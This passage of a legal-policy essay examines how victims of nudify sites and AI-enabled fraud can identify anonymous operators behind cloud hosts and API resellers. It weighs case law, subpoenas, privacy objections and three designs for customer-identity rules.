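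The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia* (December 2025) by requiring checks before publication. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classified-ads site, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that, before publication, an online marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive personal data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal basis.

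*Russmedia* is a data protection ruling, and the duty falls on a company that helps decide why and how to use the data. The Court noted that Russmedia's terms let it use advertisements for its own commercial purposes. A cloud host that only follows its customer's instructions usually has lighter duties. The ruling could matter more for a model hub that displays sexual sample images of real people next to the models that made them. It would also cover the operator of a nudify site, but an operator who is hiding will not ask customers for proof of consent.

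### How victims find out who did it

A victim can start a case without knowing the wrongdoer's name. In the United States, she can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand records from companies that may know who Doe is. English courts can order a company that became involved in a wrong, even innocently, to disclose who committed it.

American copyright owners can instead get a subpoena from a court clerk. The comics company WEBTOON obtained one on November 24, 2026, a day after it asked. Van der Sar's *WEBTOON Wants Cloudflare to Unmask Piracy Giant Comix.to and 137 Other Domains* reports that Cloudflare has until December 14 to hand over what it knows about the operators of 138 web addresses, including billing details and the names of their hosting companies. A woman who owns the copyright in the selfie on a nudify site could try the same procedure, but someone who lost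 money to an AI-written fraud could not.

WEBTOON's earlier subpoenas had mixed results. After the first round in 2023, its Korean arm said about 150 sites had closed or suspended operations. But MangaFire, a large site, has been on all four of WEBTOON's lists and is still online. Another large site, Asura Scans, has moved to a new address each year. The threat of exposure seems to frighten some operators, but others may have given false details or may live where nobody will sue them.

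An email address and a login record are often not enough to identify a customer. In an earlier case about Manga-mura, Cloudflare gave a manga artist the email addresses, IP addresses and login times connected with the site's accounts. The Intellectual Property High Court (2022) found that even a specialist investigator apparently could not identify anyone from them. It ordered Cloudflare to disclose the customer's name and address too, almost four years after the artist first asked.

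Japan now has a quicker procedure for identifying anonymous users, but a company can still contest an order. In October 2025 a court ordered a telecommunications company to identify someone who had shared videos through BitTorrent. The company objected, and the Tokyo District Court (2026) upheld the order in March, almost six months later.

These delays add up when several companies are in a chain. In example B, the victim may need a separate order against each of them. She learns whom to ask next only when the previous company answers, so she can't ask them all to preserve their records on the first day. If the reseller pools its customers' requests and hasn't recorded who sent which, she can't trace the request any further, even though the developer and the reseller have both answered honestly.

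A victim who mainly wants a site closed may not need to know who runs it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan entered a default judgment ordering WeLib, an unauthorized online library, to pay 13 publishers $19.5 million. The judge also directed hosting and internet companies to disable WeLib's web addresses, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. The publishers may never collect the money, but the order can still get the site closed. For the victim in example A, closing the site may be more urgent than learning who ran it.

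### The case against identity checks

Anonymity protects people who have done nothing wrong. A dissident, a whistleblower or a woman hiding from a violent former partner may need a website that nobody can trace to them. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized a right to speak anonymously in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. Many American courts therefore require evidence of a real legal claim before they unmask an online speaker, and some also require the person suing to try to notify the speaker.

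In *Delfi*, the European Court pointed out that a person can be anonymous to the public but known to the provider. This partly answers the objection, because a host can check identities without publishing them. It won't reassure a dissident whose government can demand the host's records. This protection also depends on courts rejecting weak requests, but a clerk can issue a subpoena for a copyright owner without such review unless someone objects.

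Nhentai, an adult comics site, did object when a publisher tried to use such a subpoena to identify its owner. The publisher then dropped the request and sued. Van der Sar (2025) reports in *Nhentai Rejects Piracy Claims, Hits Back with $500k Damages Claim for Fraud* that the site's owner, a Delaware company, denies wrongdoing and has countersued. Whoever wins, the dispute shows why a provider should not treat an accusation as proof. An operator with less money for lawyers might have lost its anonymity without a judge considering the claim.

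Identity records are also attractive to thieves. In October 2025, Discord said that hackers had attacked one of its suppliers and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Customers can't easily change their faces or dates of birth after a theft, as they could a password. A rule that made every small host collect copies of passports would give these records to companies with little experience of protecting them.

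Some honest people have no identity documents that a provider would accept. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official identification. Many more have papers that a foreign company's software can't read or that no longer match the name they use. Most of them will never rent a processor, but they may want to use an app that runs on one, and strict identity rules could apply to apps too.

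Dishonest customers can borrow or buy an identity. A simple check would have caught the beer warehouse, but it would be less likely to catch a stolen passport or a real person whom the operator had paid to open the account. One nudify site already recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts, so finding others to rent its servers might not be difficult. The check would still raise the operator's costs, and anyone paid to open an account could talk to the police.

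The most basic limit is that identifying an operator doesn't identify the operator's customers. Suppose the host in example A has a verified passport for the person who runs the nudify site. The victim can sue that person, but she doesn't know which classmate or colleague uploaded her photograph. Only the site or its payment and sign-in companies might know, and the site may have kept no records. Lawmakers could order operators to identify their users, but the most harmful operators would be the least likely to comply.

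### Three ways to design the rule

#### Checks on every customer

The simplest design would make each provider verify every direct customer, much as a bank does. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

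The proposed identity requirement rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, and President Biden signed the second, Executive Order 14110, in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. No final rule appears to have followed the proposal.

The cost of checking everyone depends on how many lawful customers it drives away. Take the cloud host in the earlier example, which has 9,900 lawful customers worth $1,000 each to society and 100 harmful ones who each cause $20,000 of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check costs $5 per customer and that 3% of the lawful customers leave because they can't or won't show documents. The checks cost $50,000, and society loses $297,000 in lawful use. Checking everyone is worthwhile if it stops at least 18 of the 100 harmful customers. But if only 15 of the host's 10,000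 customers were harmful, checking would cost more than it saved even if it stopped all 15.

In example A, the victim would have a name to pursue under this rule, though perhaps a false one. In example B, the rule would add little if each company checked only its direct customer. The developer would verify the reseller and the reseller would verify the app, but nobody would verify the user. If the rule extended to users, people would have to show a passport to use a writing aid, which seems excessive for a product that is mostly harmless.

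#### Checks above a threshold

A narrower rule would apply only to customers who use a great deal of computing power. Heim and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as an addition to Executive Order 14110, which concerned foreign customers. They wanted cloud companies to keep records on American customers too, if they used enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. They warned that unless other countries adopted similar rules, developers could move to countries with weaker oversight.

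Such a threshold exempts students and small businesses, and it could help trace someone who trains a dangerous model. It would almost certainly not cover example A, because making pictures with an existing model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a leading one. The developer in example B might have to verify a large reseller, but it would probably already know the reseller's name.

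Lawmakers could base the threshold on risk instead of size. A host might have to verify customers who sell image generation to the public, or any customer who has drawn a credible complaint. An API reseller might have to verify apps that let users upload photographs of people. These rules would cover the nudify site but not most customers. However, the host may not know what a new customer plans to sell, so many checks would happen only after the first victim complained.

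#### A defense for providers that can identify the wrongdoer

Under the last design, a provider would have a defense against secondary liability if it could give a court enough information for the victim to sue the wrongdoer. If it could not, the victim would still have to prove her claim against the provider. The law would not require any checks in advance, so a provider could decide whether to verify documents, accept only traceable payments, or serve anonymous customers and risk liability.

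How well this worked would depend on the definition of "identify". If an email address were enough, Cloudflare could have used the defense in Tokyo. If the provider lost its defense whenever a name proved false, it would bear the risk of even good forgeries and might turn away customers with unusual identity documents. A reasonable middle course would be to require the provider to collect a name and address and take sensible steps to verify them.

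The defense should also end when the provider learns what the customer is doing. Otherwise the host in example A could keep a copy of the operator's passport and go on renting to the nudify site for years. Knowing the operator's name would make the host's help easier to trace, but it wouldn't stop the images, and a victim who sued the operator might be unable to collect damages.

In example B, each company could keep its defense by naming its own customer, if it had kept records connecting that customer to the request. The developer would name the reseller, the reseller would name the app, and the app would have to name the user or face the claim itself. This would give resellers a reason to label their customers' traffic. It would also push apps to identify their users, and some might demand identity documents from everyone to be safe. An exception for low-risk apps would reduce that pressure,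 but the victim of a threat sent through one of them might then have nobody to sue.

The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Example A: nudify site on a cloud host | Example B: app that uses a reseller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on every customer | Usually produces a name for the operator, but not for the site's customers | Identifies the reseller and the app. Identifies the user only if apps must check everyone. | Burdens all honest customers and creates large stores of identity documents |
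| Checks above a threshold | Misses the site if the threshold is computing power. A risk threshold could include it. | May cover the reseller or apps that accept photographs, but not ordinary users | Depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and what the provider knows |
| Defense for providers that can identify the wrongdoer | Gives the host a reason to know the operator. Must end once the host learns of the abuse. | Gives each company a reason to keep records that lead to the next | Works only where the provider would otherwise risk liability |

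The last design seems the most promising for cloud hosts because it leaves room for anonymous customers and makes companies bear the consequences of choosing to keep weak records. But a defense helps only a company that could otherwise lose in court, so an American host that Section 230 already protects would gain nothing from being able to name its customer. To change that host's behavior, Congress would have to make the existing protection depend on keeping usable records.
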